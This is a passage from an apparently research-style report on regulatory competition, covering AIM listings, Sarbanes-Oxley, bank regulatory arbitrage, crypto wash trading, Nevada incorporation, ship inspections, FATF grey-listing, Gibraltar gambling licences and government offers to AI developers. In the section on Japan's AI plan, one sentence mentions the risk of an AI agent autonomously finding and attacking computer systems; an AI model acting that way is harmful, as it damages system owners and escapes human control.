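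A second company, General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, also went to Phoenix after a clash with California. In October 2023 one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise took its cars off the road nationwide and chose Phoenix for its restart in 2024. Unlike Uber, it restarted cautiously, first with people driving the cars and then with operators supervising the self-driving system. General Motors ended the robotaxi programme that December.

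## What studies of many firms find

Investigators examined Uber, FTX and Stanford's bank because of the harm each had done. Researchers have also compared hundreds or thousands of firms under lenient and strict rules, including many that never made the news. Most of these studies cover banks and publicly traded companies, because both must publish accounts.

### London's lightly regulated share market

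The London Stock Exchange opened its Alternative Investment Market (AIM) in 1995 for smaller, growing companies. Each company on AIM hires a financial firm, called a nominated adviser, which decides whether the company is fit to list and helps it choose which of the market's few rules to follow. The adviser has a conflict of interest because it is supposed to supervise the company that pays it. Curaçao's master licensees had the same conflict, but AIM's advisers included large banks with reputations to protect.

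Gerakos, Lang and Maffett (2013), in *Post-listing performance and private sector regulation*, cite an estimate that a company that had raised $50 million would pay about $147,000 a year to stay listed on AIM, against about $2 million on Nasdaq, an American exchange. They examined 1,601 companies that raised money when they joined AIM between 1995 and 2008, about 95% of the total. They matched 1,241 of these with companies of similar size that had listed at about the same time on more strictly regulated markets in London and the United States. The table shows what investors gained or lost if they bought at the end of the first day.

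| Time since listing | AIM, average | Matched companies, average | AIM, median | Matched companies, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | −13% | +21% | −18% | +3% |
| 18 months | −22% | +20% | −39% | −3% |
| 24 months | −31% | +16% | −57% | −11% |

After adjusting for differences such as size and industry, Gerakos and colleagues estimated the gap at 43 to 46 percentage points over 24 months. AIM companies did worse in 13 of the 14 years, and they failed much sooner. Fewer AIM shares tripled in price, so investors weren't getting more big winners in exchange for more failures. AIM companies did no better than those on the Pink Sheets, an American market with hardly any regulation.

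A falling share price is at best an indirect measure of care, because a careful company can also disappoint its investors. But if investors had known how weak these companies were, they would have paid less for the shares in the first place. One apparent reason they didn't know is that the profits AIM companies reported when they listed included unusually large amounts not yet received in cash, much of which later reversed. Returns were especially poor at companies with many small private investors.

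The study does not establish whether AIM attracted opportunistic managers or whether managers began to exaggerate only after listing there. Gerakos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that opportunistic managers may have sought out AIM because its weak oversight let them sell overpriced shares. Forty American companies listed directly on AIM instead of at home, and they had lower returns and more failures than similar companies on American exchanges. This is consistent with opportunistic managers choosing AIM, but the sample is small, and the companies were also under AIM's rules by then, so weak oversight may have contributed to the results.

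In 2007 the exchange told advisers more precisely what it expected them to check. It also fined an adviser for the first time, imposing a £250,000 penalty for failing to properly investigate a company whose £365 million in cash did not exist. The gap in 18-month returns fell from 42 percentage points to 22. The advisers may have turned away more bad companies or made the companies they accepted behave better. The improvement itself is uncertain, because fewer than 200 companies in the sample listed in 2007 and 2008, and the financial crisis soon affected all of them.

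### Who avoided the United States after 2002

In July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made chief executives certify their companies' accounts and required stronger internal controls. The Act also applied to foreign companies listed on American exchanges, and AIM's promoters toured American financial centres to advertise London as the cheaper choice.

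*Regulation and Bonding* (Piotroski and Srinivasan, 2008) examined 1,503 listings by foreign companies in the United States and Britain between June 1995 and June 2006. For 1,021 of them, the study could model how a company's size, profits, industry, home country and other characteristics affected its choice between the two countries. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not change the choices of large companies. Among smaller companies that could list on either Nasdaq or London's AIM, the likelihood of an American listing fell by about 28% after the act.

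Piotroski and Srinivasan then used the pattern from before the act to predict where later companies would list. About 90 companies chose London when the model predicted the United States, and 80% of these went to AIM. They were smaller and less profitable than the companies that did list in the United States, and fewer used one of the big accounting firms as their auditor. A few large, profitable companies, nearly all from emerging markets, listed in the United States when the model predicted London. This is what we would expect if the bonding argument is right.

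The study is useful evidence on selection because it describes companies at about the time they listed, before their new market's rules had much time to change them. But the choice of auditor is a weak indicator of care. A small company may hire a small auditor because it is cheaper, and compliance costs that are trivial for a large company can consume a small one's profits. The act may therefore have deterred small companies rather than careless ones. The study also leaves out companies that responded by listing in a third country or staying at home.

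Foreign companies already listed in the United States found it hard to escape the act because, even after leaving the exchange, most had to keep reporting to the American regulator unless they had fewer than 300 shareholders in the country. The regulator relaxed this rule in March 2007. *Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?* (Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, 2010) examined 141 companies that left between 2002 and 2008, 75 of them under the easier rule.

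Doidge and colleagues found that the companies the act hurt most, judged by how their share prices reacted when it passed, were no more likely to leave than the others. If the act's costs had driven companies out, these should have been the most likely to go. Most of the companies that left had few opportunities to grow and no longer needed money from new investors. A strict listing is worth little to a company that doesn't need to impress investors, so R in the moving rule from the theory section had fallen for them.

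Researchers disagree about whether badly run companies were the first to leave. Doidge and colleagues found only limited evidence that they were. Hostak and colleagues, whom they cite, studied 84 earlier departures and concluded that companies with weak governance left to avoid closer monitoring.

### What a strict listing is worth

In *Why are Foreign Firms Listed in the U.S. Worth More?*, Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz tried to measure the value of a strict listing using Tobin's q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. At the end of 1997, foreign companies with an American listing had a q 16.5% higher than companies from the same country without one. The difference was 37% for those listed on a major exchange. Doidge and colleagues think investors pay more because American rules make it harder for controlling owners to take money out of the company for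 themselves.

The difference remained after they adjusted for a number of company and country characteristics, but companies with better prospects may still have been more likely to list in the United States. American companies that list abroad are also worth more than those that don't, even though they were already under American rules. *Why are U.S. firms listed in foreign markets worth more?* found that this premium disappears after accounting for how highly investors valued the companies before they listed abroad. Some of the premium for foreign companies in the United States may have the same explanation. In that case, strict markets attract good companies, but the rules account for only part of the 37%.

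Making a strict market stricter does not necessarily make it more attractive. Litvak (2008), in *Long-Term Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on Cross-Listing Premia*, found that the premium investors place on foreign companies that also list in the United States shrank after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act may still have helped fast-growing companies from badly governed countries, which have a greater need than established companies from well-governed ones to show investors that they will not be cheated.

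### Banks that take their risks elsewhere

Banks often threaten to leave when a government plans stricter rules. In *Regulatory Competition in Global Financial Markets*, Ringe (2016) considers most of these threats empty. HSBC had reviewed the location of its headquarters every few years since 1992 and had never moved. More often, banks keep their headquarters where they are and book the affected business through a foreign subsidiary. American banks did this with some of their derivatives trading when their regulator tightened its rules. A study that counted only relocations would miss this, just as a list of companies testing in Arizona doesn't show which tests they kept out of California.

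In *When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play*, Ongena, Popov and Udell (2013) studied lending by 155 banks to 9,613 firms in 16 countries. Banks had lower lending standards abroad if their home country placed tighter restrictions on their activities and, to a lesser degree, if it required more capital. The effect was stronger where supervision at home was weak. Strict rules can thus shift risk to another country even if no bank relocates. However, the banks' home countries differed in many other ways, so the study can't show for certain that the rules caused the difference in lending standards.

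*Foreign Investment, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Risk of U.S. Banking Organizations* (Frame, Mihov and Sanz, 2020) found that American banking groups were more likely to have foreign subsidiaries in countries with weaker regulation and supervision, and that groups with subsidiaries in such countries were riskier as a whole. The quality of a group's internal controls and risk management was important to both its choice of countries and its risk. This suggests that how well a bank is run affects where it goes, which would be a form of selection. But risk and location could also influence each other, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra risk existed before the groups entered those countries.

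The best evidence on lenient supervision comes from banks that couldn't choose which supervisor carried out each inspection. Federal and state supervisors take turns inspecting many state-licensed American banks, on a fixed timetable. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues (2014) compared the ratings that the two gave the same bank. Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often, even though the written rules were identical. Differences between banks cannot explain this gap, because both supervisors rated the same ones.

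Banks also reported worse loans and higher capital ratios under federal supervisors. Federal supervision may have caused banks to hold more capital. The worse loans may only mean that banks admitted to losses they already had, not that their lending changed. More banks failed where state supervisors were especially lenient compared with federal ones.

These results also suggest caution in using a regulator's own ratings to measure care. A state's banks may be rated highly because they are careful or because their supervisors are generous. Generosity could explain the better ratings that Rezende found among banks that had switched regulators.

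### Fake trades on crypto exchanges

Crypto exchanges don't publish accounts comparable to those of listed companies, but their trading records contain signs of fraud. In wash trading, someone buys from themselves to make an exchange look busier than it is. *Crypto Wash Trading* (Cong, Li, Tang and colleagues, 2023) tested for this at 29 exchanges by looking for unusual patterns in the trade data. In many kinds of genuine data, about 30% of numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. People also tend to trade in round amounts, while software that generates fake trades may not.

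The regulated exchanges passed these tests. On the unregulated ones, fake trades made up more than 70% of the reported volume on average. This gap in care is much larger than any found in the studies of listed companies, and the measure doesn't depend on how closely a regulator looked. But only three of the 29 exchanges counted as regulated, meaning they had accepted supervision by New York State. Honest exchanges may have been more willing to apply, or supervision may have kept them honest. The study compares exchanges at only one time, so its data can't show which explanation is right.

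If exchanges or their customers flee from regulation, trading should fall in countries that introduce it. *The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets* (Feinstein and Werbach, 2021) compared trading around the world before and after governments adopted licensing rules, took enforcement action or announced other measures. It found almost no systematic effect. But trading volume is a noisy measure, especially if much of it is fake, so the study could have missed a modest exodus.

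Feinstein and Werbach's result is evidence against the claim that new rules usually drive a country's crypto market away, but it doesn't show which exchanges stay. It is consistent with Estonia losing most of its licences, because firms that had never traded or had served customers abroad could leave without changing Estonian trading much.

### Managers, shareholders and the choice of state

The longest-running dispute about regulatory competition concerns American company law. A company can choose which state's law governs it, so states have a reason to offer law that appeals to whoever makes the choice. The dispute is largely about whose wishes determine that choice.

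Romano (2001) argues in *The Need for Competition in International Securities Regulation* that competition between jurisdictions protects investors. Investors pay less for shares in a company whose managers could cheat them, so a company that wants to raise money cheaply has a reason to choose good rules. Small investors benefit too, because they pay the same price as well-informed institutions. When companies leave a jurisdiction, its regulator learns that a rule may be too expensive.

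Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2002), in *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law*, object that managers strongly influence where a company incorporates, and that what suits managers sometimes harms shareholders. Takeovers are the clearest example, because a buyer may offer shareholders a good price and then dismiss the managers. Managers therefore prefer states with antitakeover statutes, which make it harder to buy a company against its managers' wishes.

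Supporters of competition rely heavily on studies in which companies incorporated in Delaware were worth more than others. Bebchuk and colleagues reply that more valuable companies may be more likely to choose Delaware. And even if Delaware's law is slightly better than that of other states, competition could have made the law worse in every state.

Bebchuk and Cohen (2003), in *Firms' Decisions Where to Incorporate*, used data on 6,530 listed nonfinancial companies at the end of 1999 to test what attracts companies to a state. They estimated that states with all the standard antitakeover statutes kept 49% of their local companies and would have kept only 23% without them. California, which had none of these statutes, kept 22%. Three states had passed more extreme versions that even supporters of competition considered harmful to shareholders, but the study found no sign that companies avoided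 those states.

The estimate adjusts for other differences between companies and states, but it compares states at one date instead of following them before and after a change in the law. If large local companies lobbied for these statutes, some of the causation runs the other way. The result also gives little evidence about whether the statutes attract less careful companies. It suggests that managers like laws that protect their jobs, and careful managers probably like them as much as careless ones do.

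Romano's argument works best for large companies whose share price depends on professional investors. She accepts that individuals might trade shares in some small companies separately from professionals, and proposes that such companies disclose which jurisdiction's rules apply to them. The results from AIM suggest that disclosure might not be enough, because companies there listed openly on a lightly regulated market and small investors still overpaid. Casino customers get even less protection from professional investors, who set no price that reflects the risk to customers' deposits.

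### Nevada's companies

Nevada provides the most direct test of selection. Barzuza and Smith compared companies in Nevada, Delaware and other states from 2000 to 2011 and found that those in Nevada were 30–40% more likely to publish accounts that they later had to correct. The difference remained when Barzuza and Smith counted only serious corrections, such as those that led to an investigation, and when they matched Nevada companies with similar ones in Delaware.

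Most of the excess accounting errors came from companies that incorporated in Nevada after it had adopted broad protection for managers. Older Nevada companies came under the same law, so their accounts should also have deteriorated if the law had simply made managers careless. This suggests that less careful companies chose Nevada, although older companies may also make fewer errors because they are more settled.

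Barzuza and Smith also tested whether Nevada's law itself led to riskier accounting. They used the location of a company's headquarters to predict whether it would incorporate in Nevada. This helps isolate the law's effect if location affects where a company incorporates but has no other influence on its accounts. They found some evidence of an effect, but it was statistically significant in only one version of the test.

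Eldar found that Nevada's law did not reduce the value of the companies that chose it, particularly small ones. The savings from fewer lawsuits may have made up for the weaker protection. Barzuza and Smith found no clear effect on value either, so their disagreement with Eldar is smaller than it seems.

*In Nevada, Controlling Shareholders Are Off the Hook* (Barzuza, 2026) says that Nevada has since practically eliminated court scrutiny of self-dealing, in which the people who control a company make deals with it for their own benefit. The estimate of 30–40% describes companies that chose Nevada when its law was stricter. Better-known companies, including Dropbox and Roblox, moved there from Delaware in 2025. If enough others follow, researchers could compare the accounts of many companies before and after a move, which Barzuza and Smith could do for only a few.

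### How large is the selection effect?

Firms in lenient places had worse records in most of these studies, and the evidence from Nevada suggests that selection accounts for at least part of the difference there. But even the full difference in Nevada is far too small for careless firms to be the majority. If 10% of comparable companies elsewhere had to correct their accounts, the figure for Nevada would be 13% or 14%. If the whole gap were due to selection, error-prone companies would be only about 1.3 to 1.5 times as likely as other companies to choose Nevada. To make up most of the arrivals, they would have to be more than nine times as likely.

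The selection effect could well be larger for online casinos and crypto exchanges. Listed companies in Nevada still have to follow federal accounting rules, employ auditors and answer to investors, so a company with only bad intentions has less to gain there than on Anjouan. The crypto study's results are consistent with a much larger selection effect, but they could equally arise because a jurisdiction's rules change how firms behave. Nobody seems to have made a comparison like Barzuza and Smith's for gambling licences.

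The evidence that strict rules drive firms away is weaker than governments often assume. Large companies hardly changed their choices after the 2002 act, and the foreign companies that left American exchanges were mostly ones that no longer needed American investors. The smaller companies that chose AIM are the main exception. Banks moved risky business to other jurisdictions more readily than they relocated. Such shifts are harder for governments to notice and may matter more.

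### When governments race

If many firms do move, the strict jurisdiction may loosen its own rules to win them back. Carruthers and Lamoreaux concluded in their review that such races to loosen rules are rare. American company law shows why they can be rare even where moving is cheap. At the end of 1999, according to Bebchuk and Cohen, 33 states had each attracted fewer than ten companies from elsewhere, and only Delaware and Nevada had gained substantially more companies than they had lost. Most states had little prospect of attracting many companies and may not have tried.

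Some governments and exchanges do respond, as Delaware did to Nevada. AIM's success inspired similar markets in Italy and Japan, and in 2012 the United States exempted many smaller companies from some of its reporting rules.

Such responses can make selection harder to detect. When the strict jurisdiction copies the lenient one, the saving from moving (C in the moving rule) falls towards zero, and careless firms have no more reason to move than careful ones. Firms in the lenient jurisdiction would then look much like firms elsewhere, even if firms in both places had become less careful.

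## Rules that kept careless firms out

Under the moving rule from the theory section, a regulation can keep a careless firm from moving by lowering the compliance cost the firm would escape (C), or by raising the value of a strict licence (R) or the cost of moving (M). Shipping has some of the best figures on this, because port inspectors hold ships from every country to the same standards and publish what they find.

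### Inspecting ships where they dock

A shipowner can register a ship in almost any country. That country, called the flag state, has the main duty to check that the ship is safe. Open registries such as Panama's and Liberia's accept ships whose owners live elsewhere, so flag states compete for shipowners much as Curaçao and Anjouan compete for casinos. An owner who wants to avoid repairs can look for a flag state that rarely demands them.

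Port inspections provide another safeguard. In 1982 fourteen European countries agreed to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, which now has 27 members, according to Paris MoU (2026). Inspectors check ships against international rules on safety, pollution and the crew's living conditions, and can detain a ship with serious faults until the owner fixes them. In 2025 they made 16,474 inspections, found faults in 60% of them and detained the ship in 688, or 4.18%, according to Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026).

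The members also rank flag states on a white, grey or black list, using the detentions of the past three years. The yardstick is a detention rate of 7%, with a margin for luck. A flag with N inspections goes on the black list if its detentions exceed

0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07N × 0.93)

The Comoros had 59 detentions in 254 inspections, and its limit was 17.8 + 0.5 + 6.7 = 25. For the white list, the margin is subtracted instead of added, so the Comoros would have needed 10 detentions or fewer.

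| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands | 299 | 0 | 0% | White |
| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The big open registries are all on the white list, so welcoming foreign owners does not by itself fill a register with bad ships. But it is not very hard to get on the list. Panama is on it despite a detention rate well above the average of about 4%.

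The ten blacklisted flags accounted for about 5% of inspections over the three years and about 20% of detentions. Bad ships are overrepresented under those flags, but most detentions involved ships under other flags. Part of the gap may come from the kinds of ship each flag attracts. In 2025 inspectors detained general cargo ships in 6.8% of inspections and container ships in 2%. The figures also don't show whether the blacklisted flags attract bad ships or let good ones decay by not inspecting them. Paris MoU publishes its inspection results for download, so researchers could check whether ships were already in poor condition before they changed flag.

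Port inspections lower C, because a ship that visits European ports has to meet the same standards under any flag. The ranking of flags raises R, because a good flag saves a careful owner time and money. Ships under white-listed flags can qualify as low-risk, and low-risk ships normally face an inspection every two or three years, compared with every five or six months for high-risk ships.

Flag states often leave the technical surveys to private organisations, which shipowners pay. Curaçao's master licensees and the advisers on London's AIM market had a similar conflict of interest, but in shipping, outside inspectors record which detentions involved faults that the surveying organisation should have prevented. DNV, one of the largest of these organisations, had 26 such detentions in 18,350 inspections. Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping had six in 106.

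The worst flags still operate despite this publicity. The Comoros, Tanzania and Togo already had the most banned ships in 2016–2018, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published*, and all three are still on the black list. Members can ban a ship after repeated detentions or if it skips ordered repairs, but they banned only 19 ships in 2025. Some ships avoid inspection by passing along the coast without entering a port, and some sail under "false flags" with fraudulent certificates.

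### The grey list

FATF, which sets the standards against money laundering, judges whole countries. Its grey list names those that have serious weaknesses and have agreed to fix them by a deadline. Listing brings no formal sanctions, but banks and investors often react to it. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2021) does not call for extra checks on customers from grey-listed countries, and only encourages governments to consider the listing when they assess risk.

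FATF put Malta on the list in June 2021. Two months earlier, evaluators had found Malta's laws compliant or largely compliant with all 40 of FATF's recommendations, according to the Basel Institute on Governance. But FATF also looked at whether the laws worked in practice, as The Malta Independent (2021) reported. It wanted Malta to make sure information about companies' real owners was accurate, to punish company-service firms and other gatekeepers that failed to collect it, and to do more to detect tax crime. A similar check could have exposed the weakness of Estonia's 2020 reform.

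Malta left the list in June 2022. Only one other jurisdiction had ever completed its plan in less than a year, according to *Outcomes of the FATF Plenary in Berlin* (2022) by MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's body for evaluating money-laundering controls. But Malta had little left to do. By the Maltese media's count, it had failed to carry out only three of 58 recommendations on effectiveness. Its quick exit is therefore weak evidence on whether listing could reform a place like Anjouan. The plan also didn't cover how Malta licensed crypto firms, which reviewers criticised in 2025.

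*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, gives the highest estimate of the cost of listing. It covers 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. The paper adjusted for global and domestic conditions, because countries that do badly at preventing money laundering may lose foreign investment for other reasons. It used a statistical method to pick the most relevant factors from a long list. It found that money coming in from abroad fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was listed. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3% of GDP.

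In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) estimated a much smaller loss, between 1.3% and 2.6%. Both papers measure flows against quarterly GDP. For a country with a quarterly GDP of $1 billion, the older estimate means a loss of $76 million in a quarter and the newer one $13–26 million. The estimates may differ partly because Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate the effect of the listing itself from what banks and investors had already done during the evaluation. They also found that only 40–70% of the lost flows returned after a country left the list.

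Neither figure is an estimate for Malta. The fall was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, which suggests a smaller loss for a rich EU country, but it was also larger in economies that trade a lot, as Malta does. Tax havens may be less affected. Kida and Paetzold cite a study of 38 havens between 2000 and 2007 that found little systematic effect on their banking business.

A listing makes a licence from another country more attractive (a higher R), mostly for firms that need foreign banks and investors, which are often the careful ones. A firm that already hides its payments from banks loses less, so a listing could leave the country with a less careful mix of firms until it fixes its problems. Lagarda and Verastegui did not test whether listing reduces money laundering.

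FATF still uses its grey list to pressure governments. At the end of October 2026 it removed four countries, including Bulgaria and Monaco, and kept Vietnam on the list (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*).

### Gibraltar's few licences

FATF added Gibraltar to its list at the same meeting where it removed Malta, according to Counter Terror Business' *Financial Action Task Force*. This was awkward for a British territory that had built its gambling industry on being selective. The Government of Gibraltar's *Remote Gambling* says the territory has traditionally considered only "blue chip companies with a proven track record in gambling in other jurisdictions". In September 2025 Gibraltar had 56 licensees, far fewer than Curaçao or Anjouan, and more than half of them supplied games or software to other gambling companies.

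A company has to talk to the regulator before getting the application form. The regulator looks at who owns and controls the company, where its money comes from and what other regulators have said about it. If the company seems suitable, it gets a decision in principle, and a licence only after full checks. The regulator will probably reject an application that contains false or incomplete information. In Curaçao, by contrast, companies gave vague answers and still got licences.

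Under the moving rule, when a jurisdiction refuses a firm, M becomes infinite for that firm and destination. A careless firm may still want to move just as much, but it has to go somewhere else. Refusing some firms also makes the licence more valuable to those that get one.

A company's track record is an imperfect guide to how careful it is, though, as William Hill's settlement with the British regulator showed. Gibraltar's regulator announced ten settlements over money-laundering failings between February 2022 and November 2025. Four came while the territory was on FATF's grey list. FATF had asked for tougher penalties outside the banking sector, so the listing probably contributed, but another five came after Gibraltar left the list in February 2024. Nobody seems to have compared Gibraltar's licensees with similar companies elsewhere, so the benefit of choosing licensees carefully remains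 unmeasured.

Gibraltar has now rewritten its gambling law. Government of Gibraltar's *Gambling Bill 2025* (2025) set threshold conditions for licensees, created new penalties and required notice before anyone buys control of a licensed company. It also included a substance requirement aimed at "brass plate" companies, which exist only on paper. Licensees can meet it with offices, employees and tax payments, according to Focus Gaming News' *Gibraltar Gambling Act 2025 enters force*. Most of the law took effect on 1 April 2026, but Government of Gibraltar's *Notice of Commencement* (2026) left out sections 55 to 77. In the bill, these clauses required the regulator to approve the people in licensees' key jobs, which would have made it harder to fill those jobs in name only.

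The policy has also become less selective. Gibraltar now considers well-funded start-ups. Under the Government of Gibraltar's *Gambling (Duties and Licence Fees) Regulations 2026* (2026), a betting or casino operator with a gross yield below £20 million pays £50,000 a year for each licence, half the previous fee.

### What a licensor stands to lose

A licensor that cared only about money would accept an applicant if

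F > q × L

where F is the income the firm would bring, q is the chance that it causes a scandal and L is what the scandal would cost the licensor. (Like the moving rule, this is an illustration, not a published model.) When L is close to zero, almost any paying applicant is worth accepting. Curaçao's master licensees were in roughly that position until the courts made them liable.

Gibraltar's players live abroad too, but Gibraltar has a valuable industry to protect. Feetham (2026), in *Minister Feetham's Address at the KPMG Gibraltar Gaming eSummit 2026*, estimated that Britain's recent increase in gambling tax would cost Gibraltar about £40 million in corporate tax. By comparison, the 56 licensees would have paid about £5–7 million in annual fees at the old rates. If a scandal also cost £40 million, Gibraltar should refuse an applicant that would bring in £100,000 but had more than a 0.25%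 chance of causing one.

Tax revenue can also make a licensor less careful. If the same applicant would bring in £2 million in tax, the licensor could tolerate a 5% chance of a scandal. A government that has just lost £40 million has a strong reason to find new taxpayers. Feetham, the minister responsible for both gambling and tax, told the industry that Gibraltar was courting new kinds of business, including prediction markets, and "must avoid becoming overly cautious". He also promised to keep standards high. Under the new law, the minister or someone he appoints decides on licences, and nobody may tell that person how to decide an individual case, according to *Gambling Act Part 2 2025* (2025). This protects an appointee from political pressure but does little if the minister makes the decision himself.

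Other countries can raise L by penalizing the licensor, as FATF does when it threatens to blacklist a tax haven. The ranking of flags works similarly. With only about 30 more detentions in three years, Panama would have lost its place on the white list, and none of its ships could then have counted as low-risk. Maritime Cyprus' *Cyprus Fleet Port State Control Performance 2023* (2026) describes a 51-page analysis that Cyprus publishes of its ships' detentions, urging owners to fix common faults.

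A government won't necessarily be careful just because its own residents would bear the harm, as Arizona's light rules for test cars show. The state may have thought a fatal crash unlikely, or cared more about the jobs. It also earned no licence fees from the tests, so making licensors less dependent on fees would not have solved the problem there.

### The rules compared

The table lists these rules with those from the earlier cases. An entry such as "lowers C" gives the rule's effect when someone enforces it.

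| Feature | Effect on the moving rule | Case | Measured result | How it failed or how firms evaded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substance requirement | Raises M, lowers C | Estonia, 2020 and 2022 | Licences fell from 489 to 100 after the 2022 law | Firms rented addresses and staff in 2020; at least 68 Lithuanian firms had Estonian links |
| Customer-location licensing | Lowers C to about zero | Britain, 2014 | Large brands took British licences; £19.2 million settlement with William Hill in 2023 | Some sites serve players without a licence |
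| Home supervision of the whole group | Lowers C; raises R for banks that want foreign branches | Basel standards after BCCI | No good measure | Stanford sold deposits to Americans without an American branch |
| Separated customer money | Lowers C if it applies wherever the firm is based | FTX Japan | Withdrawals resumed after about three months | FTX.com made a similar promise without outside checks and broke it |
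| Peer review of licensors | Lowers C by exposing weak checks | Malta's crypto licensing, 2025 | Authorisation process only partially met expectations | Covered one firm, after Malta had approved it |
| Selective licensing | Makes M infinite for refused firms | Gibraltar | 56 licensees; ten money-laundering settlements | Established firms can be careless; refused firms can apply elsewhere |
| Inspection by the places served | Lowers C, raises R | Paris Memorandum | Blacklisted flags had 5% of inspections and 20% of detentions | Some ships avoid ports or use false flags |
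| International listing | Raises R | Malta, 2021–2022 | Malta completed its plan within a year; average inflows fell by 1.3–7.6% of quarterly GDP in other countries | Hurts careful firms too; effect on laundering unknown |

FTX is a useful test of these features because it was careless, rich and respected. It could easily afford to meet a substance requirement, and selective licensing might not have stopped it, since it had also fooled professional investors. The rules that protected its Japanese customers worked without anyone having to judge FTX correctly in advance.

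Selective licensing screens applicants, and peer review can improve the screening. Keeping customers' money separate from the firm's own makes any licensee more careful, including one that was honest when it applied. Port inspections force repairs on any bad ship and can ban the worst, so they both improve conduct and screen. A substance requirement mainly screens out firms that are poor or not serious, so well-funded careless firms can still get through. It helped in Estonia because so many licence holders were empty shells.

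Screening alone can still leave many careless firms with licences. Suppose that 20 of 100 applicants are careless and a licensor rejects 16 of them. It licenses 84 firms, four of them careless. If nobody inspects the firms and a quarter of the 80 careful ones start to cut corners, 24 licensees will be careless. If the licensor had accepted everyone but kept the careful firms careful, there would be 20.

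Rules that apply to firms based in a jurisdiction can also push careless firms elsewhere. Stanford left Montserrat for Antigua, some of Estonia's crypto firms reappeared in Lithuania, and some casinos left Curaçao for Anjouan. In each case the first jurisdiction may have improved its register without making customers any safer. Rules that apply where a firm's customers are, or where its ships dock, are harder to escape by moving, but a firm can still ignore them, as unlicensed casinos do in the Netherlands.

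It is hard to tell how much of an improvement is real and how much comes from careless firms moving elsewhere, because almost nobody counts them across a whole industry. Port inspections come closest to such a count. The Paris black list shrank from 14 flags in 2018 to 10 in 2025, but the share of inspections that ended in a detention rose from about 3% in 2019 to 4.18% in 2025. Inspectors may have become stricter, ships may have become older, or bad ships may have moved to flags with better records.

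## What governments now offer frontier AI developers

Several governments are competing for frontier AI developers, but few offer them looser safety rules. Most offer electricity, chips, money, permission to train on copyrighted work, or a promise that the law will be predictable. Careful developers want these things as much as careless ones do, so the offers should attract both. In the moving rule from the theory section, they work like T, the gain from subsidies or lower taxes. Japan and a few American states come closest to offering light-touch regulation.

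### Japan's law without fines

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. The law contains no penalties, according to *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank. The only duty the law places directly on companies is to "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures. The government can investigate cases where AI has violated people's rights and advise the companies involved. Japanese media expect that it could also publish the names of the worst offenders.

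South Korea's AI law allows fines of up to 30 million won (about $21,000), while the EU's allows up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. For a frontier developer, the Korean maximum is hardly different from no fine, and being named in the Japanese press might well do more harm.

The act serves the government's aim of making Japan "the world's most AI-friendly country". Japan ranked only 12th in the world for private investment in AI, and the Future of Privacy Forum thinks the law is probably meant to attract investment by burdening companies less than other countries do. That makes it a light-touch offer, but Japan had few AI rules to loosen because it had relied on voluntary guidelines until then. Unlike Estonia's 2017 crypto law, which dropped existing restrictions, Japan's act added a weak duty where there had been none. Japan's data protection law still applies to AI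 companies.

The government kept the same aim in *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), published in July. The plan also calls for "responsible agile governance", which combines legal measures, controls built into the technology and clear responsibilities inside organisations. One risk it describes is an AI agent that finds weaknesses in computer systems and attacks them without human help.

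Most of the plan is about persuading Japanese factories, hospitals and government offices to use AI, because the country is short of workers. It also warns against depending too heavily on any one country or company. Japan therefore seems to want frontier developers' products more than their headquarters. OpenAI opened a Tokyo office in April 2024, a year before the act, and Anthropic opened one in October 2025, but neither moved its main research there.

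The plan acknowledges that by 2025 Japan had fallen further behind faster-growing countries in both AI use and private investment. This is weak evidence about whether the act's light-touch approach works, since the act had been in force for only about half of that year.

### Saudi Arabia's draft law on data embassies

Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025. Despite the name, it would not regulate AI. It would create "data embassies", data centres on Saudi soil that follow another country's law. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes three kinds:

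- A private hub would hold a foreign government's data for that government's sole use, under its own law and a treaty with Saudi Arabia.
- An extended hub would belong to another operator, such as a company, and would also follow the law of a guest country that has an agreement with Saudi Arabia.
- A virtual hub would belong to a Saudi-registered provider, but its customers' data would follow the law of the customers' own country, whose courts could issue binding orders about it.

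The Saudi cabinet could end any of these arrangements to protect national security.

If a French company stored its data in a virtual hub, French courts would still have power over the data. The draft would therefore do little for a company trying to escape strict rules at home, and would mainly reassure companies that distrust Saudi courts.

Saudi Arabia has apparently not enacted the law. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a guide current in May 2026, describes it as a draft, and no sign of enactment has appeared since. The country has no other AI law, but regulators have been adding policies, mostly non-binding. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) lists a responsible AI policy and a national framework for managing AI risks among those issued since March.

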